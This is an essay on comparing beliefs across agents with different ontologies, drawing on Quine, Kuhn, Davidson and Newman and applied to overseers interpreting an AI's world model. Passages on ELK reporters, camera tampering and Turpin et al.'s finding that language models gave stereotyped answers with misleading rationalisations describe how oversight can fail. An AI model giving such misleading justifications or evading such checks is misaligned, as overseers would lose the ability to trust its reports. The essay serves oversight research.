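# Comparing beliefs between agents whose world models use different variables

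## Beliefs, world models and variables

Two agents' beliefs are usually compared by looking at the probabilities they assign to the same list of possibilities. The larger the differences, the more the agents disagree. This method fails when the agents describe the world in different terms, because they then have no common list. Philosophers of science encountered this problem in disputes between old and new theories, and psychologists encounter it in ordinary disagreements. It has become a practical problem in AI safety because the people who oversee an AI system want to know what it has worked out, and it may represent some of that in terms no human uses. A method of comparing beliefs is of little use to them if it can show no disagreement even when the AI believes something they would badly want to know.

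In 1633 the Roman Inquisition convicted Galileo of heresy for holding that the sun is at the centre of the universe, where Pope Urban VIII placed the Earth. *Dimensions of Disagreement* (Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) uses the two men to distinguish two meanings of "disagreement". They would give very different probabilities that the sun is at the centre, but nearly the same probability of a solar eclipse on a certain date, because the early sun-centred and Earth-centred models made very similar predictions of what an observer on Earth would see. An examiner who asked only questions like the one about the eclipse would record Galileo and the Pope as agreeing about the solar system.

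In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It made almost perfect predictions for solar systems it had not seen, with an R² (a measure of fit whose maximum is 1) above 0.9999. The researchers then trained it further to output the gravitational force on each planet. This should have been easy if the network already used Newton's quantities, but it did badly. When the researchers fitted formulas to its force predictions on five different samples of solar systems, they got five different formulas, none of them Newton's.

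Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found part of the reason. They trained transformers on simplified orbits and varied how many past positions the network could use. With two past positions, a linear fit to the network's internal activity recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999; with a hundred, R² fell to about 0.9. The order reversed for the numbers that describe the shape of the elliptical orbit, with an R² of about 0.998 for a hundred positions and 0.9 for two. An R² of 0.9 still means that most of the information is present, and a good fit does not prove that the network uses the quantity. Still, two networks trained on the same orbits appear to have organised the same task around different quantities, and their predictions of the planet's next position would not have revealed the difference.

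### World models

We can describe what differs in these cases by writing a world model as W = (S, P, Ω, O). S is the set of possible states, each one a complete way the world might be or a complete history of it. P assigns each state a probability. Ω (omega) is the set of possible observations, such as every video that a certain camera might record. O maps each state to the observation it would produce. The human's world model is W, and the AI's is W′ = (S′, P′, Ω, O′). Both agents look at the same video or instrument, just as Galileo and Urban looked at the same sky, so Ω has no prime. They may still believe different things about what lies behind it.

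When an agent observes ω, it rules out every state s for which O(s) ≠ ω and rescales the probabilities of the remaining states so that they sum to 1. The result is P(s | O(s) = ω), the probability of state s given that the agent saw ω. This is Bayes' rule for the case where each state determines the observation.

Authors use the term "world model" differently. Vafa and colleagues define it as a set of states together with a mapping from each input to its state, with no probabilities involved. The difference hardly matters for a long record of a planet's positions, because the record determines the state. It matters a good deal when one observation fits several states. For example, a thermometer may read 20 degrees because the room is mild or because the thermometer is stuck, and an agent who sees the reading needs P to work out how likely each explanation is.

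A variable is a way of sorting the states into cells, one cell for each value. "Tomorrow's weather" might sort them into a rainy cell and a dry cell and ignore every other respect in which they differ. A belief is the probability an agent assigns to a state or to a value of one of its variables; in the second case one gets it by adding up the probabilities of the states in the cell. The whole set of variables in an agent's world model is its ontology. (Philosophers also use the word for the study of what exists, which is a larger matter.)

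Observables are what both agents can see or record. A latent variable is one that a model uses to explain the observables but that nobody observes directly. In the astronomers' case, the positions of lights in the sky are observables, and which body circles which is latent. Most of what an overseer wants to ask an AI concerns latent variables, since the overseer can see anything on the video for himself.

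### Ways in which variables fail to match

Ontology mismatch occurs when two agents' variables cannot be paired one to one. It takes several forms, some of which cause more trouble than others.

The mildest difference between two variables is one of grain. One variable is finer than another if each of its cells lies wholly inside a cell of the other, as "14 degrees" lies inside "cool". Vafa and colleagues may have found a case in networks that predict moves in Othello, a game played with two-coloured discs on 64 squares. The networks' top choice was a legal move about nine times in ten, but further tests suggested that they lump together different positions that have the same legal moves. When the researchers trained one network to reconstruct the board, it often got discs wrong but the set of legal moves right. A human player's variable has a cell for each position, while the network's seems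 to merge many of them. A variable that merges positions in this way is enough to find legal moves, but it can't always show which side has more discs, because positions with the same legal moves can have different disc counts.

Two variables can also cut across each other, so that each groups together things the other separates and neither is finer than the other. The standard example is the word "planet". Wray explains in *Thomas Kuhn, The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* that in Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy a planet was a wandering star, one that does not move with the fixed stars. For Copernicus, a planet is a satellite of the sun. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* notes that the sun was therefore a planet for Ptolemy but not for Copernicus, and the Earth was a planet only for Copernicus. Mars is a planet on both accounts,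 so two astronomers could use the word for years before noticing that they meant different things by it.

In the orbit experiments, it is also true that neither the ellipse nor the force determines the other. Two planets of equal mass at different points on the same ellipse are subject to different forces, even though every number that describes the ellipse is the same for both. If they instead pass through the same point on different ellipses, the force on each is the same. Converting one description into the other therefore requires extra information, such as the planet's position on the ellipse.

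Sometimes one agent has a variable with no counterpart in the other's world model. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) study how such a gap might be detected from the inside. They define concept frustration as a contradiction that arises when an unobserved concept creates relations among known concepts that cannot be made consistent within the existing ontology. For example, a physician with no concept of infection might find that fever and cough occur together in one town but not in the next, with nothing in his notes to explain the difference. In synthetic data and in real language and vision tasks, Parisini and colleagues could detect this kind of frustration in a network's internal representations. Adding the missing concept to a model built from human concepts brought that model's representation of the other concepts closer to the network's. These results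 are encouraging, but a missing variable that does not disturb the known concepts would cause no frustration.

The last form is the most awkward, because one agent's variable may presuppose something that the other denies. Where the chemist Joseph Priestley saw dephlogisticated air, Antoine Lavoisier saw oxygen, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's phrase. Phlogiston was a substance that burning bodies supposedly gave off, and dephlogisticated air was air with the phlogiston removed. Both men could point at the same jar, but the question "how much phlogiston is left in it?" has an answer only in Priestley's world model. Lavoisier could not simply add the missing variable, as the physician could add infection, because he would first have to give up his own chemistry.

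### An example with eight states

As a toy example of cross-cutting variables, suppose the world is in one of eight equally likely states, numbered 1 to 8. The human has a single variable, with one cell for states 1–4 and another for states 5–8. The AI also has a single variable, with cells for states 1–3, 4–6 and 7–8.

| State | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
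| Human's cell | 1–4 | 1–4 | 1–4 | 1–4 | 5–8 | 5–8 | 5–8 | 5–8 |
| AI's cell | 1–3 | 1–3 | 1–3 | 4–6 | 4–6 | 4–6 | 7–8 | 7–8 |

The human's beliefs are 1/2 and 1/2, and the AI's are 3/8, 3/8 and 1/4. The AI's variable has more cells than the human's but isn't finer, because its middle cell contains state 4 from one of the human's cells and states 5 and 6 from the other. If the AI finds that the world is in 1–3, it also knows which of the human's cells the world is in, but if it finds 4–6, it has learned just as much about its own variable and still doesn't know the human's cell.

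The example simplifies the problem by defining both variables on a common list of eight states, so a reader can see where their cells overlap. A human and an AI have no such list. Each has only its own variable, S or S′, and most of the difficulty is working out how the two fit together.

### Entropy, conditional entropy and KL divergence

Comparisons of beliefs often use three quantities from information theory. The first is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. It is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible outcome and the sum runs over all of them. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. Eight equally likely states have an entropy of 3 bits, which is the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to find the right one.

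Conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains about one variable once another is known. Suppose that in a forecaster's world model, the barometer is low on half of all days, and rain is certain on those days and has a probability of 1/2 on the others. Overall, she gives rain a probability of 3/4, and the entropy of her forecast is 0.81 bits. After she checks the barometer, she has no uncertainty on half the days and 1 bit on the other half, so the conditional entropy of rain given the barometer is the average, 0.5 bits. The calculation requires only a joint distribution, which gives a probability for every combination of the two variables' values, so the variables need not have matching values or even the same number of values.

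KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares two distributions P and Q. It is the expected number of extra bits one spends in encoding outcomes drawn from P with a code built for Q. In the notation of *Monoparametric family of metrics derived from classical Jensen-Shannon divergence* (2017) the formula is

D(P, Q) = Σ pᵢ log₂ (pᵢ / qᵢ).

A second forecaster, who has no barometer, gives rain a probability of 1/2. If P is his forecast and Q is the first forecaster's, the rain term is ½ log₂(½ ÷ ¾), or −0.29, and the dry term is ½ log₂(½ ÷ ¼), or 0.50. The total is 0.21 bits. Swapping P and Q gives 0.19 bits, so the measure is not symmetric and is not a distance in the everyday sense. The formula also fails if Q gives zero probability to an outcome that P allows, because it then divides by zero.

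One can work around that last failure, but comparing two ontologies raises a more basic one. Each term of the sum pairs pᵢ with qᵢ, the probabilities that two agents give to the same outcome i. *A primer on information theory, with applications to neuroscience* (2013) accordingly defines KL divergence only for distributions over the same base space. The human's beliefs (1/2, 1/2) and the AI's (3/8, 3/8, 1/4) are over different sets of outcomes. Pairing their probabilities by position in the list would be arbitrary and would leave one of the AI's unpaired. The sum is therefore undefined, rather than large or infinite. Over the eight underlying states, however, the two agents hold the same distribution, so their KL divergence is zero, even though one of them has a variable that the other lacks.

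Cai and Lim (2020), in *Distances between probability distributions of different dimensions*, point out that all the common measures have the same restriction, including the Wasserstein metric, which depends on how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. They give two ways to define a KL divergence between, for example, a uniform distribution on a line segment and a bell-shaped one in three-dimensional space. One is to project the three-dimensional distribution onto a line, in every direction and with every shift, and keep the smallest divergence between the result and the uniform distribution. The other is to consider every three-dimensional distribution that could be projected to the uniform one, and keep the smallest divergence between any of these and the bell-shaped one. Cai and Lim prove that the two methods always give the same number.

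This distance discards too much information for comparing beliefs. It is zero whenever one distribution is a rotated and shifted copy of the other, or of a projection of the other. For example, the distance is zero between a forecast that a reactor will warm by about five degrees and a forecast that it will cool by about five degrees, each with the same spread, because they are shifted copies. The method compares the shapes of the two distributions but ignores what the axes stand for, which is almost all an overseer cares about.

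### Divergence and representational misalignment

The Galileo case mixes divergence with representational misalignment. Divergence is a difference between the probabilities that two agents assign to the same possibilities. It can be measured by KL divergence or by simple subtraction. Representational misalignment is a difference in how two agents represent the thing they are judging, whatever their judgments are. Researchers usually estimate it by comparing which items each agent treats as similar.

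Oktar and colleagues work through the combinations using the question of whether vaccines should be mandatory. A probability of 0.8 stands for believing that they should be, and 0.2 for disbelieving it. The researcher measures one part of each person's representation, which is whether they think scientific research or corporate profit drives vaccine development.

| | Same account of vaccine development | Different accounts |
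|---|---|---|
| **Same judgment** (0.8 and 0.8) | Both credit scientific research, and both trust it | One credits research and the other companies, and each trusts the institution he credits |
| **Different judgments** (0.8 and 0.2) | Both credit scientific research, but only one trusts it | One credits research and trusts it, the other sees a product made for profit and does not |

Two of the four cells are surprising. People with the same account can reach opposite judgments because they differ in something nobody measured, in this case trust, and people with different accounts can reach the same judgment. Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in a draft with the same main title, state that differences in account and differences in judgment are neither necessary nor sufficient for each other. The cell can also depend on the question. Galileo and Urban belong at the top right when the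 question is about an eclipse and at the bottom right when it is about the centre of the universe.

The top right cell is the most worrying one for an AI, because the answers match and so give no reason to check further. Oktar and colleagues argue that common training methods push systems into this cell. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards a language model for outputs that human raters approve of, which reduces divergence from the raters but may leave the underlying representation unchanged. Their evidence is an experiment by Turpin and colleagues (2023), who gave language models ambiguous crime stories with two suspects and swapped the suspects' race and gender between versions. The models tended to name the suspect from the stereotyped group and then justify the choice with irrelevant details of the story. These models are now old, so the result is weak evidence of how common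 the fault is today. It does show that the bias could be detected by comparing the models' judgments on pairs of questions that differed in one respect.

That comparison takes more than a single question. One answer can reveal a divergence, but Oktar and colleagues think that finding misalignment requires at least a pattern of divergences across a range of judgments. Even people who are well placed to find it do so poorly. Oktar and colleagues cite a study in which teachers were fairly good at identifying which facts their pupils had got wrong, but much worse at noticing that a child's whole model of the circulation included the heart and body but gave the lungs no role.

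### Why shared evidence can widen a disagreement

Oktar and colleagues argue that people who disagree can rationally move further apart after seeing the same data if they represent the data differently. Psychologists once regarded this as irrational. Ross and Anderson wrote in 1982 that it defied "any normative strategy imaginable" for taking in new evidence.

Their example is a speaker who argues that humans are changing the climate. One listener assumes that what this speaker says tends to be true, and the other assumes that it tends to be false. Suppose both listeners initially give the claim a probability of 1/2, but the first thinks the speaker is right three times in four and the second thinks he is right one time in four. After one statement, Bayes' rule takes the first listener to 0.75 and the second to 0.25. A second, independent statement takes them to 0.9 and 0.1. The listeners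 started with the same belief about the claim, heard the same statements and reasoned correctly, yet each further independent statement will move them further apart.

The argument is sound, but both listeners in the example use the same variables, namely whether humans are changing the climate and what the speaker says about it. They differ in the probabilities that connect the two. Asking each listener how often the speaker is right could turn the hidden difference into an ordinary, measurable divergence. The same is true of trust in the vaccine case. Representational misalignment, as Oktar and colleagues use the term, is therefore broader than ontology mismatch. It includes differences that one more well-chosen question would expose, as well as differences that the other agent has no words to ask about.

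Data can also fail to settle a disagreement because both sides predicted them. Stars look the same size all year round. An astronomer who put a motionless Earth at the centre expected this because he thought the stars never get nearer or further away. His opponent expected it too, because he thought the stars were so distant that the width of the Earth's orbit made no visible difference. Each could count the observation as support. The two theories predicted different cycles of phases for Venus, however, so observing Venus could distinguish between them. Two agents with different world models likewise need evidence for which O and O′ give different predictions, and someone has to know both models fairly well to look for it.

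Oktar and colleagues qualify their distinction by noting that whether two agents count as aligned depends on which parts of their representations a researcher measures. If the researcher could capture everything relevant to the judgment that the two agents could express, alignment would guarantee the same judgment, provided that they also reasoned alike. Misalignment would still not guarantee different judgments, as the example of the astronomers shows. If the researcher measures only the judgment itself, divergence and misalignment are the same thing. Real studies fall between these limits. The level of detail also matters, since two people may agree on which planets resemble each other but disagree about what planets are made of.

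A survey that asks only where vaccines come from will count two people who answer "research" as aligned, even if one is trusting and the other distrustful. Adding a question about trust would reveal the difference, but someone has to think of it first. Anyone who has argued about vaccines could do so fairly easily. Liu and colleagues acknowledge a corresponding limit in their work on orbits. They found force inside a network, but their method requires knowing beforehand what to look for, and they already knew about force from Newton's work.

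## Whether different conceptual schemes can be compared at all

Unlike the researchers who studied orbits, an overseer may not know beforehand what to look for inside an AI. Philosophers spent much of the twentieth century arguing about whether anyone in that position can compare beliefs. They usually spoke of conceptual schemes, which are systems of categories for sorting the world, roughly like the ontology of a world model. Their evidence was speech and old scientific texts, and some of their conclusions depend on having no other evidence.

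### Quine's rival translation manuals

In 1960 the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine asked how a linguist could translate a language without a dictionary, an interpreter or a related language. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes his example, in which a rabbit runs past, a native speaker says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Lo, a rabbit". She tests her guess by pointing at other things and asking "Gavagai?". The speaker assents when a rabbit is in view and dissents when she points at an owl.

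After enough trials she can be confident about the whole sentence, but she still does not know that the word refers to rabbits. Whenever a rabbit is in view, so are an undetached part of a rabbit and a brief stage in a rabbit's life. A speaker whose word referred to either of those would have given the same answers.

She might try pointing to a rabbit on Monday and again on Tuesday, and asking whether this is the same gavagai as that. To ask, she must already have decided which native expression means "is the same as". Suppose the speaker answers yes. One manual translates "gavagai" as "rabbit" and the expression as "is the same as". A rival manual has "rabbit stage" and "is a stage of the same animal as". The answer is correct on both, and Quine thought one could always make such compensating adjustments. His argument runs:

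1. The only facts that could make a translation right are facts about what speakers would assent to or dissent from in each possible circumstance.
2. Rival manuals can fit all of those facts and still give incompatible translations of many sentences.
3. So no fact makes one of the manuals right.

As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses, Quine meant that there is no right translation, not that the right one is hard to find.

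The first premise is the weak point for AI, because an overseer can examine more than behaviour. If a network tracks rabbits in a video, a researcher can check whether it carries one record forward from frame to frame or makes a new one each time. Carrying one record forward would be some evidence for "rabbit" over "rabbit stage". But the researcher has to interpret the record, and Quine could raise the same doubt about that interpretation. Later theorems answer him by instead adding assumptions about the agents' world models.

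The rabbit example is also less of a problem for comparing beliefs than it seems. A rabbit is present in exactly the states in which an undetached rabbit part is present. Since a belief is a probability assigned to a set of states, both translations attribute the same belief to the speaker. Quine's claim is a more serious problem for theoretical sentences. He allowed that one manual might translate a native sentence into a truth and another might translate it into a falsehood, provided that no possible observation would prompt the speaker to assent to the sentence. Few of an overseer's questions are beyond the reach of every possible observation. For example, today's instrument readings may not show whether a valve is open, but someone could walk over and look.

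### Kuhn's incommensurable theories

Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend both introduced the term "incommensurability" in 1962. In *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability*, Kuhn (1983) recalled that they had both held that terms such as "force" and "element" often change meaning when the theory around them changes, and that neither theory's vocabulary can then define every term in the other. This claim is fairly modest, since it allows many terms to keep their meaning from one theory to the next.

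Kuhn's readers disagree about whether his incommensurability thesis was always so moderate. Sankey reads Kuhn's first discussion as suggesting that supporters of incommensurable theories can't communicate and have no neutral experience to appeal to, and thinks Kuhn later retreated. McDowell (2025) argues that the thesis was local from the start. The later version is easier to test. In that version, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, translation fails for small groups of interdefined terms because the two theories sort the same objects into different kinds.

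In *The Road since Structure*, Kuhn explained why one can't simply add the missing terms to a conceptual scheme. Two kind terms cannot refer to any of the same things unless one kind includes the other, as "animal" includes "dog". No dog is also a cat, for example. When naturalists found the duck-billed platypus, they could not place it in two existing kinds and had to redesign part of the classification. Ptolemy's and Copernicus's categories of planet both include Mars, but only Ptolemy's includes the sun and only Copernicus's includes the Earth, so on Kuhn's principle no single list of kinds can contain both categories.

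In the example with eight states, the human's cell 1–4 overlaps the AI's cell 4–6, and neither includes the other. One can still sort the states by both variables at once, into 1–3, 4, 5–6 and 7–8, and work out every belief of either agent by adding up the probabilities of these smaller cells. Overlap alone therefore does not prevent comparison. Kuhn could fairly reply that nobody gives a historian the list of eight states, and that "state 4" may be a kind no scientist would ever generalise about. These replies show that a common sorting may be hard to find or awkward to use, but not that none exists.

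### Davidson's argument against untranslatable schemes

Davidson (1973), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argued that the idea of incomparable schemes made no sense. He noticed that defenders of the idea described the supposedly incomparable schemes without much trouble. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf held that Hopi and English could not be "calibrated", yet he conveyed the content of Hopi sentences in English. Kuhn described science before a revolution in the language used after it.

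Davidson separated two cases. In total failure, no significant range of sentences in one language translates into the other. In partial failure, some sentences translate and some do not. His argument against total failure has these steps:

1. People have different conceptual schemes only if their languages do not translate into each other.
2. To call something an untranslatable language, rather than noise, one needs a test for being a language that does not itself rely on translation.
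3. The usual tests are that a language organises the world (or experience), or that it fits the world (or experience).
4. One can only organise something with parts. A person can arrange the shoes and shirts in a closet, but an instruction to organise the closet itself and leave its contents alone would baffle anyone. To describe the parts that the alien language arranges, we must pick them out in our own terms, and a language that arranges those parts must be a good deal like ours.
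5. To fit all possible evidence is simply to be true. The test for an alien scheme then becomes "largely true but not translatable".
6. We do not understand truth, as applied to a language, apart from translation. The logician Alfred Tarski required a theory of truth to yield, for each sentence *s* of a language, a statement of the form "*s* is true if and only if *p*", where *p* is *s* itself or its translation into our language.
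7. So we can make no sense of a language that is largely true and wholly untranslatable.

The argument depends most on step 6, which is also the easiest step to doubt. A child of five may have good reason to think that what her mother says about mortgages is mostly true, though she could not put any of it into her own words. Davidson would presumably reply that the child knows her mother is talking because she understands many of her mother's other sentences. That seems right, but it makes the example a case of partial failure of translation. The example also raises the possibility, which Davidson explicitly set aside, that translation may work in only one direction, since the mother can express everything the child believes. An AI might likewise be able to express everything its overseers believe while they could not express some of what it believes, and the overseers need translation from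 the AI's terms into their own.

Davidson's argument allows for partial failure of translation. He grants that one language may have simple predicates that match no predicates in another, which is an ontology mismatch. He adds that we can identify such a gap only because the two languages pick out the same objects and most of the translation around it succeeds. He concludes that partial failure could never give an interpreter grounds for calling someone else's concepts or beliefs *radically* unlike her own. An overseer can accept this conclusion and still worry, because one untranslated belief about a valve could cause an accident.

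In the notation for world models, the set of observations Ω is a list of videos or instrument readings that humans can describe in their own words. The notation therefore doesn't repeat the mistake that Davidson attacked, which would be to treat Ω as raw content and the states S and S′ as two schemes for organising it. Ω is a piece of shared language, so agents who share it are in Davidson's partial case. The networks trained on orbits are also in this case, because researchers understood the predicted positions even when they could not say what produced them.

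### Differences of belief and differences of meaning

Davidson also makes a claim about partial failure that bears directly on measurement: no general principle or appeal to evidence can force us to decide whether a speaker differs from us in meaning or in belief. Suppose you and a friend see a ketch sail by, and he says, "Look at that handsome yawl." (Both boats have two masts but differ in where the smaller one stands.) He may have mistaken the boat, or he may use "yawl" for what you call a ketch. You have observed only that he holds a sentence true, which depends on both what he means and what he believes. If he had a clear view, you will probably decide that he uses the word differently.

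For example, suppose an AI gives a probability of 0.9 that a chemical plant will be safe this year, and its overseer gives 0.3. The AI's variable "safe" may mean that there will be no explosion, while the overseer's means that there will be neither an explosion nor a leak. If both give 0.9 to no explosion and 0.3 to neither event, their beliefs about the plant are the same, and the whole gap of 0.6 comes from their different definitions of "safe".

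One more question, about leaks, would settle this example. The reply would need interpreting too, as Davidson would point out, but each reply rules out some combinations of meaning and belief, and people resolve misunderstandings this way every day. His claim is best read as a warning that the split between divergence and representational misalignment depends on the chosen translation. A study that reports either number should also report how it matched the variables.

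Kuhn answered Davidson by distinguishing translation from interpretation, which Melogno (2020) describes as a response to objections from both Davidson and Hilary Putnam. In *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability*, Kuhn holds that a historian can't translate an older theory into a later language, but can and must interpret it in that language. The historian learns the old vocabulary as a second language and explains it at length. On this view, Davidson's point about Kuhn's own lucid descriptions of older theories no longer counts against Kuhn, because in them he teaches the old language rather than translating it sentence by sentence.

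Wang (2002), in *Taxonomy, truth-value gaps and incommensurability*, considers untranslatability too ill-defined to support Kuhn's incommensurability thesis and rebuilds the thesis on truth-value gaps. A sentence that is true or false in one language may be neither in another, so even someone who understands both may fail to communicate across them. For example, if Lavoisier is asked for the probability that a jar contains much phlogiston, he may say zero. But if he rejects the whole question, he will also say zero for a little phlogiston and for exactly none. His answers then add up to zero instead of one, and anyone who recorded only the first would mistake his rejection of the variable for an ordinary disagreement about its value.

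### What structure leaves open

If the meanings of words are so hard to pin down, one might hope to compare two world models by their structure alone and ignore what the parts are called. Bertrand Russell proposed something close to this in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), where he held that we know only the structure of the unperceived world. The mathematician Max Newman replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), which takes its definition of shared structure from Russell. Two systems have the same structure if their members can be paired so that related members of one always correspond to related members of the other. For example, a group of acquaintances has the same structure as a map with a dot for each person and a line between those who know each other.

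Newman's objection is short:

1. If we know only structure, all we can say is that *some* relation gives the world a structure W. We can say nothing about which relation it is.
2. Given any collection with the right number of members, there is a relation that gives it structure W. One can define the relation by listing the pairs.
3. So to say that the world has structure W tells us nothing except how many things there are.

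Russell might have required the relations to be real, not mere lists of pairs. Newman showed that this hardly helps, because once the objects have names, they stand in real but trivial relations such as "denoted by letters of different alphabets". Russell might then have required the relations to be *important*, but nobody can compare the importance of relations they know nothing about. Newman concluded that we need to know at least one relation directly, such as being next to each other in space and time. Historians generally think that Russell conceded the point in a letter of April 1928, but Landini (2017), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, argues that the surviving text of the letter is missing a crucial "not".

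The same thing happens with the eight states. Suppose the overseer learns only that the AI's variable has three cells, containing three, three and two states. Any eight states can be sorted that way, and there are 560 ways to do it if the cells are labeled. With the original cells 1–3, 4–6 and 7–8, the AI can tell which of the human's cells the world is in from two of its three cells. With cells {1, 2, 5}, {3, 6, 7} and {4, 8}, it never can, even though the structure is the same. Shared observables reduce this freedom by supplying the kind of known relation that Newman asked for, but only for variables that affect what the agents can observe.

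Putnam later made a related argument about what words refer to. Any permutation π of the objects in the world gives a new reference scheme, in which a name that referred to object *a* refers to π(*a*), and a predicate that was true of certain objects is true of the objects π assigns to them. "*a* is F" is then true under the new scheme exactly when it was true under the old one, and the same holds for sentences of any complexity. If π assigns an egg to the diamond, for example, "The diamond is in the vault" is now about the egg, and "is in the vault" is true of whatever π assigns to the things in the vault. Putnam argued that if the only constraint on reference is that it make our sentences true, any of these schemes could be the correct one. David Lewis replied that some candidate referents are more natural than others, and that words refer to the natural ones.

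A complete reshuffling does not affect comparisons of beliefs. The sentence about the diamond is still true in exactly the states where the diamond is in the vault, so its probability does not change. But an interpretation that matches the intended one only on the sentences someone has checked can be wrong about the sentences no one has checked.

### Reporters and cheap truth

This worry applies directly to the reporters proposed in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). A reporter is a component trained to answer human questions from a model's internal computation, for cases where the model has information that the cameras do not show. One contributor to the debate, writing as a logician, has pointed out that the training feedback comes only from a human teacher. Training therefore favours any interpretation of the model's internals that makes the teacher's answers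 true. In ordinary translation, a speaker of the other language can object to a wrong interpretation, but the reporter gets no such correction from the model.

Logic guarantees many such interpretations. Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any consistent set of sentences in standard logic is true under some interpretation, and logicians know procedures for building one. A large enough network has many internal quantities, so a reporter could map "diamond" onto whichever one fits the teacher's answers. Each answer would then count as true under the reporter's dictionary, even when the teacher was wrong about the vault.

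The argument shows that bad interpretations exist, but not that training will find them. Asking more questions rules some of them out, and a complexity penalty should disfavor a dictionary with a special entry for every case. The post's author doubts that this is enough, since a reporter could learn a general procedure for predicting the teacher and then build the dictionary to fit those predictions. He suggests training reporters on the work of researchers who study networks' internal mechanisms, and tracking each internal term from the point in training where it first appears. Such a reporter would at least have to take account of how the network works, though it would also copy any mistakes its teachers made consistently.

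### The bias from charity

Human translators also favour agreement, and Davidson thinks they have to. An interpreter who knows neither what a speaker means nor what he believes can only begin by assuming that the speaker is mostly right. This assumption, known as the principle of charity, makes translation possible, but it also makes the translation less reliable for measuring disagreement.

Let d(T) be the disagreement that one finds with translation T. An interpreter who picks the most agreeable candidate reports the smallest value of d(T). If the correct translation T* is among the candidates, that value can't be larger than d(T*), and it will be smaller whenever some wrong translation produces more agreement. Measured disagreement is then biased downwards. (If the correct translation is missing from the list, the error can go either way.)

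The bias from choosing the best-matching translation can be large. Suppose an overseer asks ten yes-or-no questions and tries a thousand candidate translations of a network's internal state, each of which matches her answers only by chance and independently of the others. There is about a 62 per cent chance that at least one candidate agrees with her on all ten. With a hundred questions, the best candidate would typically agree with her on about 66. That is still more than the 50 expected by chance, but she would be much less likely to conclude that the AI shared her opinions.

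Davidson's version of charity is more careful than this. He wants agreement only as far as simplicity and common sense allow, and he leaves room for explainable errors, such as misjudging a boat in fog. But *Untranslatability of Theories with Different Vocabularies* identifies a potential tension between interpreting an author's claims as true and interpreting him as rational. If a chemist today translates Priestley's "dephlogisticated air" as "oxygen", many of Priestley's reports about the jar come out true, but his explanation of why things burned so well in it (the air had room for more phlogiston) no longer makes sense. If the chemist instead keeps the explanation intact, Priestley comes out as reasonable but wrong about the air.

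A better procedure is to choose the translation using questions on which the agents have no reason to differ, then keep it fixed for the disputed ones. This removes the incentive to explain away each new disagreement. The procedure still fails if two candidate translations agree on every undisputed case. For example, "the diamond is in the vault" and "the camera shows a diamond" agree until someone tampers with the camera.

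### What each position allows one to measure

The philosophers' positions would permit different measurements of the AI at the chemical plant.

| Position | What the overseer can measure | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Quine | Whether the AI accepts the same whole sentences as she does under the same observable conditions | What its individual terms refer to, and any belief that no possible observation bears on |
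| Kuhn | Differences in probability on questions in shared terms, such as tomorrow's pressure reading | Differences on terms that sort the plant's states in conflicting ways, which she can learn to understand but can't translate one for one |
| Davidson | Particular disagreements, given that most of the translation works | How much of a disagreement about "safe" is belief and how much is meaning |
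| Newman | Whether two world models match in structure under a relation she already knows, such as which event causes which reading | Which parts correspond, if she has no such relation |

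## Translating a belief from one set of variables to another

Once an overseer has chosen a map from the AI's states to her own, she can use it to measure how much their beliefs differ. She uses the map to convert the AI's probabilities into probabilities over her own states. These now cover the same possibilities as the probabilities she already had, so she can compute the KL divergence between the two. How much she should trust the result depends on how she got the map.

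### The intended map

In the notation for world models, the map she wants is a function c from S′ to S. It takes each state in the AI's model to the state in the human's model that correctly describes the same situation. This is the intended map. If the AI models a garden as a mass of cells and fibres, c groups them into trees. If the AI's state includes a photograph taped in front of a vault's camera, c takes it to the human state in which the diamond is gone and the camera shows a picture of it. (A shortcut that asked what a human would conclude from the video would get this case wrong.)

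With c in hand, the comparison takes four steps:

1. The AI sees ω and updates, which gives P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω).
2. For each human state s, the overseer adds up the probabilities of all the AI states that c takes to s.
3. She updates on the same ω herself, which gives P(s | O(s) = ω).
4. She computes the KL divergence between the results of steps 2 and 3.

Step 2 usually loses detail, because many AI states map to one human state. An AI might distinguish a thousand ways for bacteria to spread through a patient's lungs where the human's model has only "sick". The lost detail doesn't matter if the human only wants to know whether the patient is sick. Translation is harder when one AI state fits several human states, because the map then has to give a probability distribution over them, and someone has to choose the probabilities.

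### How much the eight-state example leaves open

Suppose that in the example with eight states, the AI has gathered evidence and now gives probability 0.2 to its cell 1–3, 0.7 to 4–6 and 0.1 to 7–8. The human has seen nothing new and still gives each of her cells 1/2. What probability does the AI give to her first cell, 1–4?

All of the AI's cell 1–3 lies inside the human's cell 1–4 and none of cell 7–8 does, so the choice of map doesn't affect how much of their probability goes to 1–4. Cell 4–6 lies partly inside. Let q be the share of its probability that the map gives to state 4. The AI's translated credence in 1–4 is then 0.2 + 0.7q, which ranges from 0.2 to 0.9. Because the human's credences are 1/2 and 1/2, the KL divergence of the translated belief from hers is 1 bit minus the entropy of the translated belief.

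| Share given to state 4 (q) | AI's credence in 1–4 | Divergence from the human |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.28 bits |
| 1/3 | 0.43 | 0.01 bits |
| 3/7 | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.53 bits |

The AI's belief is the same in every row, but depending on the map, it translates to strong doubt, exact agreement or near certainty. An interpreter who followed the principle of charity would pick the third row and report no disagreement.

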